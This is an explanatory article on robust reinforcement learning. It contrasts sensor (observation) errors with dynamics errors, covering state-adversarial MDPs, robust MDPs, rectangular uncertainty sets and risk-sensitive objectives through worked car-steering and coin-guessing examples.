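# Observation errors and dynamics errors in robust reinforcement learning

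## Where errors enter the loop between an agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for them, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Most such agents learn in a simulator and then operate elsewhere, such as on a robot, in a car, or in a power grid. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep them working when the deployment environment differs from the simulator.

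Deployment can differ from simulation in two ways. The agent's observations may be wrong because a sensor is noisy, dirty or under attack. Or the observations may be accurate, but the environment responds to the agent's actions differently than the simulator did because the robot is heavier or the road is wetter. Researchers have built separate theories for these two errors, with different adversaries and guarantees, but the theories confusingly share much of their vocabulary.

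### A car in a crosswind

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for tasks such as keeping a car in its lane in a crosswind, using an imperfect position sensor. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, the transition probabilities, and a distribution over starting states.

To keep the arithmetic easy, let the true state s be the car's offset in metres from the centre of the lane, positive to the right. (A real controller would also need at least heading and speed.) An action a is a sideways correction that, in still air, moves the car from s to s + a. The transition kernel P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' given the present state and action. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are fixed, the history adds no information about what comes next.

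A policy, π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or a probability distribution over actions. The simple policy used here steers back by exactly the offset that the sensor reports.

Suppose the reward is 1 for every time step the car stays in the lane and 0 for every step after it first leaves. The return is the sum of these rewards over the drive, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a car that never leaves the lane has a return of 100, and one that leaves after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5. The value of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy and kernel. The nominal model is the kernel assumed in training or in a proof.

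### One time step, and four places for an error

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four "subtimes": the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can interfere at any of them. Corrupted rewards do harm during training, so they don't matter for an agent that is already deployed. For such an agent, the transition itself replaces the reward on the list, as in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024).

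```
  true state s ----> observation ŝ ----> action a ----> next state s'
       ^                   ^                ^       ^
      (1)                 (2)              (3)     (4)

  (1) true state    something moves the car
  (2) observation   the sensor misreads the offset
  (3) action        the steering delivers a different correction
  (4) transition    the car responds differently from the model
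```

The next state follows from the true state s and the action a. The observation ŝ matters only through the action.

Suppose a car is 0.3 m to the right of centre. With no error, the sensor reads 0.3 m, the policy steers 0.3 m left, and the car ends the step at the centre. Three different errors could each leave it 0.2 m to the right instead. The sensor could read 0.1 m, causing the policy to steer only 0.1 m left. The sensor could read correctly and the policy could request 0.3 m, but worn steering could deliver only 0.1 m. Or the sensor and steering could both work, but a gust could push the car 0.2 m to the right during the manoeuvre. A camera above the road would record the same path in all three cases.

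The effect of an error in the true state depends on when it happens. If a gust moves the car from 0.3 m to 0.5 m before the sensor takes its reading, the sensor reads 0.5 m and the policy corrects fully by steering 0.5 m left. If the gust comes after the reading, the policy steers only 0.3 m left and the car finishes 0.2 m off. McMahan and colleagues attack the state before the agent observes it. Schott and colleagues distinguish perturbations of the "next state", which the agent observes before its next decision, from perturbations of the "current state", which changes after the decision. They classify both, along with errors in the action, as changes to the dynamics.

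A misreading of 0.2 m is plausible. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, 2019) uses US lane widths, road curvature and permitted vehicle sizes to calculate how accurately a self-driving passenger car must know its position. On freeways, the sideways error must stay within 0.57 m, and within 0.20 m for 95% of the time. On local streets, the limits are 0.29 m and 0.10 m. So a car that meets the freeway requirement may still misread its offset by more than 0.2 m one time in twenty.

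Misreadings and gusts can produce the same path, but they need separate theories because only misreadings act through the policy. If a gentler policy steers back by half the reported offset, a misreading of 0.2 m shifts the car's next position by only 0.1 m, while the gust still shifts it by 0.2 m. Schott and colleagues make the general point that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the decision, whereas a change in the dynamics acts on the next state directly. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this distinction to training methods. It notes that a policy whose actions change little between neighbouring states has some protection against false observations, but that the same smoothness guarantees nothing against a shift in the dynamics, because that disturbance comes after the decision.

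Errors in the action can be modeled with an action adversary, a worst-case process that changes the action between the agent's choice and its execution. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define two forms in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the first, the adversary has probability α of replacing the agent's action with its own. In the second, the environment always receives the blend (1−α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues liken the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, which for the car means a gust and a steady crosswind. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a simpler variant that adds a perturbation of limited size to the agent's action.

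### The two worst-case problems

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the theory of false observations its present form by introducing the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added observation adversary ν, which shows the agent a false state ν(s) in place of the true state s. The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the environment still transitions from s.

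The problem would be trivial if the adversary could show the agent anything, so ν(s) must lie in a perturbation set B(s), the set of false observations allowed when the true state is s. For the car, B(s) might be every reading within 0.2 m of the true offset. This worst-case model differs from the older partially observable MDP, in which observations follow fixed probabilities. The adversary always shifts the reading in whichever direction does the most harm over the rest of the drive, whereas a random sensor error is sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right.

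False observations can make an agent fail even when its policy is not a neural network, the kind of model known for changing its output when someone alters a few pixels. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world where the policy is an exact table and is optimal when the agent's observations are correct. An adversary that could report each cell as one of its four neighbours repeatedly sent the agent into a trap.

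How much an adversary can do depends heavily on the shape of B(s). The usual choice allows every coordinate of the state to be wrong by up to the same amount ε. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, tested this choice on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by adding a constant error to one coordinate at a time and averaging the reward over 20 episodes. The policy scored 3,548 without error and 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle. The same error in the torso's angular velocity cut the score to 415. A single ε is therefore a poor measure of how severe a test is, and results for two robots at the same ε are hard to compare.

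In a robust MDP, the agent sees the state s correctly but knows only that the transition kernel P lies in some set 𝒫, the uncertainty set. Satia and Lave studied such problems as early as 1973, but the usual references are two papers from 2005. The technical report behind one of them, *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), assigns each state and action a set of possible next-state distributions and defines the value of a policy as the lowest expected reward over those sets. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) has the same motivation, which is that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, and estimates of those probabilities are often poor in practice.

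Researchers often call the adversary in this problem "nature". In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui allowed nature either to fix the kernel permanently or to pick a new one at every step. For the car, the first is an unknown but steady wind and the second is a gusty one. Iyengar's results also require rectangularity, which means roughly that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others.

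Here are the two problems side by side, with P₀ for the nominal model and rₜ for the reward at step t.

| | State-adversarial MDP | Robust MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | ν, with ν(s) in B(s) for every s | P, anywhere in 𝒫 |
| Action | aₜ drawn from π(· ∣ ν(sₜ)) | aₜ drawn from π(· ∣ sₜ) |
| Next state | sₜ₊₁ drawn from P₀(· ∣ sₜ, aₜ) | sₜ₊₁ drawn from P(· ∣ sₜ, aₜ) |
| Objective | max over π, min over ν, of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] | max over π, min over P, of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] |

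The objectives look nearly identical, but in the first problem the adversary works through the policy. Changing the policy therefore changes what the adversary can achieve, and there may be no policy that is best from every state. In the second problem, the set 𝒫 stays the same whatever the agent does. Zhang and colleagues recommend the robust MDP for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length, and their own model for measurement errors.

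### Measuring how far a false observation changes the policy

To quantify the damage an observation adversary can do, we need to measure how much the policy's action distribution changes when the agent sees ŝ instead of s. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

Suppose the car chooses randomly between two actions, left and right. When the sensor correctly reads 0.3 m, the policy steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. When it falsely reads 0.1 m, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of each action differs by 0.3 between the two readings, while the probability of "left or right" is 1 in both. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, which is 0.3. The two random choices can therefore be coupled so that the false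 reading changes the action only 30% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the value a policy loses to the worst observation adversary is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s). The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same distance but maximizes it over ŝ separately for each state s.

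For the car, the constant is 19,802. A distance of 0.3 would then permit a loss of about 5,940, when the whole value is at most 100. The bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005, so it is almost useless as a guarantee for this car. Zhang and colleagues mainly use it to justify penalising the distance during training, and the size of the constant hardly matters for that purpose. The distance also ignores how similar two actions are, so under a deterministic policy any two different steering corrections are at distance 1, even if they differ by a millimetre.

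### "State attack" and "robust RL"

These papers sometimes use the same phrase for different errors, and "state attack" is the most confusing case. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes a "state perturbation attack" in which the attacker falsifies what the agent observes without changing the underlying MDP. McMahan and colleagues use "state attack" to mean an attack that moves the environment into another state. The name "state-adversarial MDP" is also misleading, because the adversary in that model never changes the state.

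| Work | Term | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* | state perturbation attack | the observation |
| Chen and colleagues | state attack | the observation |
| McMahan and colleagues | perceived-state attack | the observation |
| McMahan and colleagues | state attack | the true state |
| Schott and colleagues | current state perturbation | the true state |

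"Uncertainty set" also has two meanings. In the robust MDP literature it means a set of kernels, while Chen and colleagues use it for B(s), the set of false observations. Using "perturbation set" for observations and "uncertainty set" only for kernels is safer.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness in the robust-MDP sense, which readers should not confuse with robustness to false observations. Chen and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for both. A claim that a method "improves robustness" is therefore incomplete until the reader knows which arrow in the diagram the experimenters disturbed.

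### Three questions

A guarantee against observation errors does not always cover dynamics errors of the same size. Suppose a proof shows that the car stays in its lane under any misreading of up to 0.2 m. If the policy steers back by the full reported offset, the proof also covers gusts that push the car by up to 0.2 m. The car's next offset is then the push from the wind minus the sensor error, so both errors can move the car equally far. With the gentler policy, this argument fails because a gust moves the car twice as far as a misreading of the same size.

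Real cars face both errors on the same drive. Under the full-strength policy, the effects of the worst misreading and the worst gust add up to 0.4 m. Few systems combine the two errors by simple addition, and it is far from obvious what guarantees are possible when an adversary controls the observations while nature controls the transition kernel.

Where engineers focus their effort ought to depend on which error causes more failures in practice. But the more common cause is hard to identify from a record of what the vehicle did, because a misreading, a steering fault and a gust can all leave the car 0.2 m to the right of centre.

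## Chance, ignorance and an opponent: three meanings of uncertain dynamics

The wind that pushes the car out of its lane can be uncertain in three ways. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains even when the model is known. A gusty wind pushes left on one step and right on the next, even if engineers know the statistics of the gusts perfectly. The second is epistemic uncertainty, ignorance of the model that data can reduce. An example is a steady wind of unmeasured strength, because the car could estimate its strength while driving. The third is an opponent who picks the wind at every step to do the most harm. Real weather doesn't behave this way, but many proofs assume it does because a policy that copes with the opponent also copes with any wind the opponent could have picked.

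The uncertainty set 𝒫 of a robust MDP could describe either the possible values of an unmeasured constant or the options open to an opponent. Designers have to decide which they mean because the two have different objectives. Below, R is the return in one episode, J(π,P) is the expected return of policy π under kernel P, and κ is an opponent's rule for picking a kernel from 𝒫 at every step.

| What is uncertain | What the policy should maximise |
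|---|---|
| Chance, under a known kernel P₀ | E[R], or a risk measure of R that gives bad outcomes extra weight |
| Which fixed kernel in 𝒫 is the true one | J(π,P) averaged over the plausible kernels, or its minimum over 𝒫 |
| What an opponent will do next | the minimum of J(π,κ) over all rules κ |

### Ten guesses at a coin

A player guesses heads or tails for ten rounds, sees the result each time, and scores a point for every correct guess. The chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8.

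If the player knows that the coin is fair, every strategy has an expected score of 5. A cautious player might care more about the bad games than about the average, and could measure them with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. The worst tenth of games average about 2.3 points, whatever the strategy.

Now suppose the chance of heads stays at either 0.2 or 0.8 for the whole game, and the player doesn't know which. A sensible strategy is to guess whichever side has come up more often so far, and to guess at random when the two sides are tied. The chance of a correct guess is 0.5 in the first round, 0.68 in the second and third, and 0.79 by the tenth. The expected total is about 7.2, only about 0.8 points less than the 8 expected by a player who knew the chance of heads.

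If an opponent resets the coin before every round, without seeing the guess, the record is useless. A player who picks heads or tails with equal probability is right half the time however the coin is set, and so still expects 5 points. The expected score of a player who follows the majority falls from 7.2 to about 3.2, because an opponent who knows the strategy can predict most of the guesses and set the coin against them.

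Finally, the opponent may set the odds separately for each guess, so that the coin matches the player's guess with probability 0.2, whether the guess is heads or tails. This is equivalent to letting the opponent see the guess before choosing the coin. Every strategy then has an expected score of 2 points.

### Rectangular sets

When the game is written as an MDP, the state records the round number and whether the last guess was right, so that the reward can depend on the result. The kernel then reduces to twenty probabilities of being right, one for each of the two possible guesses in each of the ten rounds. The versions of the game differ only in how these probabilities constrain one another.

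When the opponent sets the odds separately for each guess, all twenty numbers vary independently between 0.2 and 0.8. The set of possible dynamics is then state-action rectangular, or sa-rectangular, which means it is a product of separate sets 𝒫ₛₐ, one for each state and action.

When the opponent resets a single coin each round, the two numbers within a round must add up to 1, because making heads more likely makes tails less likely by the same amount. The ten rounds remain independent. This set is state rectangular, or s-rectangular, meaning it is a product of sets 𝒫ₛ, one for each state. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but not the other way round.

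If the same coin is used all game, all twenty numbers depend on one unknown. The odds in round one then determine the odds in round ten, so the uncertainty set is non-rectangular.

Grand-Clément relates these sets to what an opponent knows when it moves. If the opponent picks the transition after seeing both the state and the action, the agent in effect faces the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. If the opponent sees the state but picks before the action, the agent in effect faces the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. For the fixed coin, these larger sets give the game with separate odds and the game with a fresh coin each round. Each enlargement adds kernels to 𝒫, so it can lower the worst case but cannot raise it.

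### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimisation over kernels. For an s-rectangular set it reads

v(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)].

For an sa-rectangular set, nature's best reply to one action does not depend on the probability of the others, and the equation becomes simpler:

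v(s) = maxₐ min over P in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σₛ′ P(s′) [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)].

We can solve the coin game by working backwards from the last round, with γ = 1. If the player guesses heads with probability x and the coin lands heads with probability θ, the chance of a point is xθ + (1−x)(1−θ). At x = 0.5 this is 0.5 for every θ, while any other x lets the opponent make it lower. The value is therefore 0.5 with one round left and 5 with ten rounds left. With separate odds, the minimum chance of a point is 0.2 for either guess, which gives 2 points over ten rounds.

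For games without a last round, robust value iteration starts from any guess at v, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to cut it to a hundredth of its starting size.

The inner minimisation adds computation to ordinary value iteration, but often not much. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, use sets in which the absolute differences from the nominal next-state probabilities may sum to at most ρ. The minimisation then reduces to a search over a single number in the sa-rectangular case, and over one number per action in the s-rectangular case. They also prove that in some robust MDPs, the best policy for the nominal model, which ignores the minimisation, has a lower worst-case return than choosing actions uniformly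 at random. The same is true of the coin game if the nominal coin lands heads 60% of the time. The best policy for that coin always says heads, and it scores 2 against an opponent who resets the coin, while random guessing scores 5.

The equation finds the worst kernel for each state separately, so it works for rectangular sets. If 𝒫 ties the states together, it may contain no single kernel that combines these worst cases, and the computed value is then too low. The missing condition is that one kernel in the set must be worst in every state at once. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) call this simultaneous solvability in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and prove that, among convex sets, only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular ones meet it for every reward function.

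### Which problems are tractable

A policy is stationary if its choice of action depends only on the current state. Stationary policies need little memory to store and little computation to run, so it matters whether any of them is optimal.

| Set | Coin game | Worst-case score | Optimal policy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | separate odds for each guess | 2 | stationary and deterministic | efficient for the usual sets |
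| s-rectangular and convex | fresh coin each round | 5 | stationary, may need to randomise | efficient for the usual sets |
| general | coin fixed at 0.2 or 0.8 | 7.2 | may need memory | NP-hard |

An sa-rectangular set doesn't have to be convex. For s-rectangular sets, the best policy's action probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

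A problem is "NP-hard" if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The problem here is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to find its worst kernel. Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this from Goh and colleagues, in which there is only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. A token moves between n towns along a given network of roads and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature chooses the probability of each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town add up to 1, and those of the roads into each town must do so too, which couples the states.

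Nature minimizes the return by keeping the token away from home. The average time between visits cannot exceed n steps, and the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The return reaches this bound only if the token can visit every town exactly once before coming home. Finding the worst case therefore determines whether such a tour exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

Memory can matter even in small problems. In a guessing game described by Grand-Clément, the agent keeps returning to one state and collects a reward of 1 when its guess matches a hidden setting, which is permanently either 0 or 1. With γ = 0.99, the best stationary policy guarantees 24.9. A policy that guesses at random once, remembers the outcome, and plays accordingly from then on guarantees 49.3. Only one state is uncertain, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, but it contains only two kernels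 and is not convex.

If nature could also fix the hidden setting anywhere between 0 and 1, it would choose the equivalent of a fair coin. Memory doesn't help against a fair coin, so the guarantee would return to 24.9. Likewise, in the ten-round game, a player who follows the majority is guaranteed 7.2 points if the coin is at 0.2 or 0.8, but only 5 if it could be anywhere in between. Random guessing also guarantees 5, so the two strategies score the same under a worst-case objective over the whole interval, even though following the majority is better for every fixed coin except the fair one.

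For convex s-rectangular sets, the guarantee is the same whether nature fixes the kernel permanently or changes it at every step. This simplifies proofs because one calculation covers both cases. It also means that the guarantee is no stronger when a real road or robot stays roughly the same from one second to the next.

### One road, one friction coefficient

An example with friction shows the drawback this convenience can have. A tall van has to take a bend and then swerve around an obstacle. On a slippery road, it has a 10% chance of sliding off at the bend but no chance of tipping over in the swerve. On a road with high grip, it never slides but has a 10% chance of tipping. Nobody has measured the friction coefficient, which is the same at both places. The van therefore fails on 10% of trips on either road, and on slightly fewer if the friction is somewhere in between and the two risks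 change linearly with it.

A rectangular set lets the friction vary independently between states. In the worst case, the road is slippery at the bend and grippy at the swerve, and the calculated risk rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. No real road of this kind is that risky. If a detour had a 15% risk whatever the friction, a planner using the rectangular set would take it, even though the original route is always safer. So besides overstating risk, rectangular sets can rank two policies in the wrong order.

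Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, argue that rectangular sets are very conservative when a few underlying factors drive many transitions. They instead write every next-state distribution as a weighted average of a few shared distributions, called factors, and let nature choose each factor once. An optimal policy for such a set is stationary and deterministic, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policies had better worst-case and nominal rewards than policies built for an s-rectangular set.

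A later result by Grand-Clément and colleagues weakens the case for this approach. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the worst case over a set of shared factors equals the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Every factor has a nonnegative weight in every transition, so the version of a factor that is worst in one state is worst in all of them, and letting nature choose separately for each state does not make the worst case any worse. The improvement that Goyal and Grand-Clément measured must therefore come from comparing their set with a different rectangular set, not from the coupling itself. The van example does not fit this model because low friction hurts at the bend and helps in the swerve.

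Another remedy is to limit how often the kernel can depart from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which allow at most K departures in an episode. If the coin is normally fair and an opponent may set separate odds in at most three rounds, the worst case is 7 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.1 points, instead of 2. The planner solves the problem by adding the number of remaining departures to the state. However, the agent has to see each departure as it happens, and the next state alone may not reveal it. The limit also suits rare faults better than an error in the friction value, which is the same at every step.

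### Averages and percentiles

Instead of optimising for the worst case, a designer who does not know the true kernel can take a Bayesian approach, assigning probabilities to the kernels in 𝒫 and maximising the average return. If every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 is equally likely, random guessing in the coin game scores 5 on average and following the majority scores about 5.8. A player who knew the bias would average 6.5. Learning therefore improves the average score, although it did not improve the worst case over the same interval. Training in a simulator with randomised physics aims to maximise a similar average, with the engineers' chosen ranges as the prior.

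A policy with a good average return across the plausible models can still do disastrously under a few of them. As a compromise, Delage and Mannor (2010) proposed a percentile objective, which maximizes the return a policy reaches under, say, 90% of the plausible models. In the coin game, the player who follows the majority expects at least 5.03 points with 90% of the coins and at least 5.66 with half of them.

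A designer can also build the uncertainty set from data. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) describes a method by Wiesemann and colleagues that uses a record of past states and actions to construct a set containing the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case return over the set is then a lower bound on the true return with the same confidence. Suppose the player has watched 100 flips of the same coin and seen 70 heads. A 95% interval for the chance of heads runs from about 0.61 to 0.79, so always guessing heads should earn at least 6.1 points. More flips would narrow the interval and raise the bound, but they would do neither for a coin the player already knows to be fair.

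This guarantee depends on the coin staying the same. If someone swaps it after the hundredth flip, the interval describes the wrong coin.

### Risk aversion as a worst case over models

Accounting for chance with a risk measure can be the same calculation as accounting for uncertainty about the model with a robust MDP. Many common risk measures, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), equal the lowest expected return over a set of altered probability distributions. For CVaR at level λ, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the original probability of any outcome by at most 1/λ.

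For example, the worst tenth of games with a fair coin average 2.3 points. An adversary who can make any sequence of ten flips up to ten times as likely as it would be with a fair coin can lower the expected score to the same 2.3, but no further. Forcing one flip to go against the player doubles the probability of each remaining sequence. The adversary can therefore force three flips, which makes the remaining sequences 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely, but not a fourth, which would make them 16 times as likely. The limit applies to the whole game, so the more of it the adversary uses on early flips, the less is left for later ones.

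Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved this correspondence for MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. Minimising the CVaR of the total cost is equivalent to minimising the expected cost under the worst transition-model errors that fit within one budget for the whole episode. Because all steps share this budget, the altered probabilities generally depend on what has already happened. Grand-Clément makes the same point about risk measures of the total return. They correspond to sets of distributions over whole trajectories, which in general require history-dependent transitions.

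Applying the risk measure separately at every step removes the shared budget. Suppose each round of the fair-coin game is valued by the mean of its worst 62.5% of outcomes. Misses make up 50 percentage points of that 62.5% and hits make up the other 12.5, so each round is worth 0.125/0.625 = 0.2 points, for a total of 2 points. This equals the value of the game in which an opponent sets separate odds for each guess. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved general versions of this equivalence for risk measures applied step by step. He also showed that an exponential utility, another standard way to penalise risk, corresponds to an opponent who may choose any kernel but incurs a penalty based on its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the nominal kernel.

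Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, found a related equivalence between robustness and regularisation, which adds a penalty to the objective to stabilise training. A penalty on the policy alone, such as the common penalty on predictable actions, protects only against uncertain rewards. Protecting against uncertain transitions requires a second penalty that depends on the value function. For simple uncertainty sets, this penalty has an explicit formula and replaces the inner minimisation.

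These results are useful because algorithms for one problem can solve the other, but chance and ignorance are still different. A player with a fixed, unknown coin can learn about it from the flips. The risk-averse player with a fair coin and the risk-neutral player facing an opponent have nothing to learn from them, though both may calculate a value of 2.

### Learning during the episode

The car in the earlier example steers 0.3 m left to reach the centre but ends the step 0.2 m to the right of it. If its sensor is accurate and the wind is steady, the wind must push it 0.2 m to the right on every step, so the car can steer 0.4 m left and finish the next step exactly at the centre. If the 0.2 m came from a gust that is independent of the next one, the car should steer only 0.2 m left to correct its offset. Steering the extra 0.2 m would make things worse, because it would compensate for a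 push that has already happened.

An agent can therefore adapt only if something stays the same for long enough to be learned. Against an opponent, memory does not improve the best guarantee if the uncertainty set is rectangular, and the opponent can exploit a predictable way of learning, as happened when the majority strategy fell to 3.2 points. Learning a policy from scratch against an opponent is even harder. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Even-Dar and colleagues (2004) that learning is NP-hard when an adversary may choose the transitions without restriction. In Dong and colleagues' method, the agent therefore trains only on the nominal model and computes the worst case from what it has learned there.

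Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that ignorance of the kernel changes the kind of problem an agent faces. An agent trained on a limited number of environments cannot tell exactly which environment it is in when it enters a new one. The environment's identity acts as a hidden part of the state, even if the agent observes everything else correctly. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable MDP). In the coin game, the hidden part is the coin's bias, and the counts of heads and tails contain everything the player has learned about it.

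One example is an agent that classifies an image and may guess again after a mistake. On the training images, the best policy names the right label immediately, so the agent has no reason to learn to remember its mistakes. On a new image, a policy without memory can repeat a wrong label until time runs out, while one that remembers its mistakes moves on to the next most likely label.

### The same division for sensors

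Sensor errors can also come from chance, ignorance or an opponent. Electrical noise varies randomly from one reading to the next, a camera mounted slightly off centre has the same unknown error in every reading, and the observation adversary ν picks the most harmful reading in B(s). The objectives in the table at the start apply here too, with a set of possible sensors replacing the set of kernels.

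However, the car can detect a steady wind from its sensor readings but not a constant sensor error. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.2 m too far to the right. When the car moves 0.1 m left, the reading also moves 0.1 m left, as it would with a perfect sensor. No sequence of readings reveals the error, and the car will settle 0.2 m to the left of centre while the sensor reads zero. To discover the mistake, it needs a second sensor or an event such as touching the lane marking. By contrast, a steady wind of 0.2 m per step shows up in the next reading.

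Random errors reverse the advantage. Memory helps with sensor noise because, if the car moves as its model predicts, combining several noisy readings gives a better estimate of its present position than the latest reading alone. Remembering past gusts doesn't help predict the next one if gusts are independent.

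## Translating observation errors into action errors and transition errors

A misreading affects the car only through the actions its policy chooses. If we fix the policy, we can therefore replace the false observation with a process that the car observes correctly, but in which its actions, or their effects, differ from the nominal model. We can then check when a proof about one kind of error also covers the other. Changed dynamics usually can't be translated back into false observations.

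### The induced kernel

Suppose the car is 0.3 m to the right of centre, and the policy steers left with probability 0.9 when the sensor reads correctly and 0.6 when it falsely reads 0.1 m. Steering left brings the car back to the centre with probability 0.8, while steering right does so with probability 0.1 because of an occasional gust. The probability of reaching the centre is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 with the correct reading and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 with the false one.

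The general form of this sum is the induced kernel, the state-to-state probabilities that result when policy π acts on observations corrupted by ν:

P^{π∘ν}(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) P(s'|s,a).

When π and ν are both fixed, they together form a single policy that acts on the true state, so the ordinary Bellman equation gives its value. Zhang and colleagues use the same sum to find the worst adversary for a given π. They treat the adversary as an agent in its own MDP, where each action is a false observation chosen from B(s), the transitions follow the induced kernel, and the rewards have the opposite sign.

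### From false observations to wrong actions to wrong dynamics

If the true state is s, false observations can only make the agent draw its action from one of the distributions in {π(·|ŝ) : ŝ in B(s)}. An action adversary that may choose any distribution from this set can therefore reproduce every effect of false observations. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes attacks on observations and attacks on actions as two ways of perturbing the policy.

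They also use this translation to build stronger attacks. In Atari games, a false observation is a whole image, but the action is one of at most 18 joystick commands. So their attacker first learns which change in the action probabilities would do the most long-term harm, then searches for an image that produces it. They prove that some optimal attack lies on the outer boundary of the reachable policies, so the search can push the policy as far in each direction as the perturbation set allows.

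*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out that, for a deterministic policy π with numerical actions, a sensor error η in state s has the same effect as adding π(s+η) − π(s) to the action. For the gentler policy that makes half corrections, the steering error is always half the sensor error. For a neural network policy, there may be no useful limit on the action error, because a small η can cause a large change in the action.

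The same work concludes that more robustness to action errors can only improve robustness to errors in the estimated state. This is true for a fixed policy, for instance when engineers redesign a robot's body to tolerate worse commands, but it can fail when the extra robustness comes from changing the policy. For example, if the car has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m at every step, switching from half corrections to full ones reduces the typical offset from 0.115 m to 0.1 m when the errors are in steering, but raises it from 0.058 m to 0.1 m when they are in the sensor. Full corrections bring the car back faster after a push, but they also pass on all of the sensor noise.

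The next translation turns wrong actions into wrong dynamics. Let ε(s) be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all ŝ in B(s). For any set E of next states, a false observation changes the probability of landing in E by

Σₐ [π(a|ŝ) − π(a|s)] P(E|s,a).

Each P(E|s,a) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed ε(s). In the example, the action probabilities change by 0.3 and the chance of reaching the centre changes by 0.21. The second change is smaller because the two actions sometimes have the same result.

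To express this as a robust MDP, we need to change the kernel so that it has the same effect when the agent sees the true state and acts normally. One such kernel makes "steer left" act like "steer right" a third of the time. The chance of reaching the centre after steering left falls from 0.8 to about 0.567, steering right works as before, and the overall chance is again 0.52. In general, the changed kernel differs from the nominal one by at most ε(s), averaged over the policy's actions.

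The words "on average" matter because many robust MDPs instead limit the change for each action separately. Suppose the car steers right with probability 0.1, and only steering right leads to an exit. A false reading that makes it always steer left changes the action distribution by just 0.1 but cuts the chance of taking the exit from 0.1 to zero. A changed transition kernel can reproduce this effect only if "steer right" never leads to the exit, which is a change of 1 for that action. A robust MDP that allows a change of only 0.1 per action would therefore give a false guarantee that the car takes the exit with probability at least 0.09.

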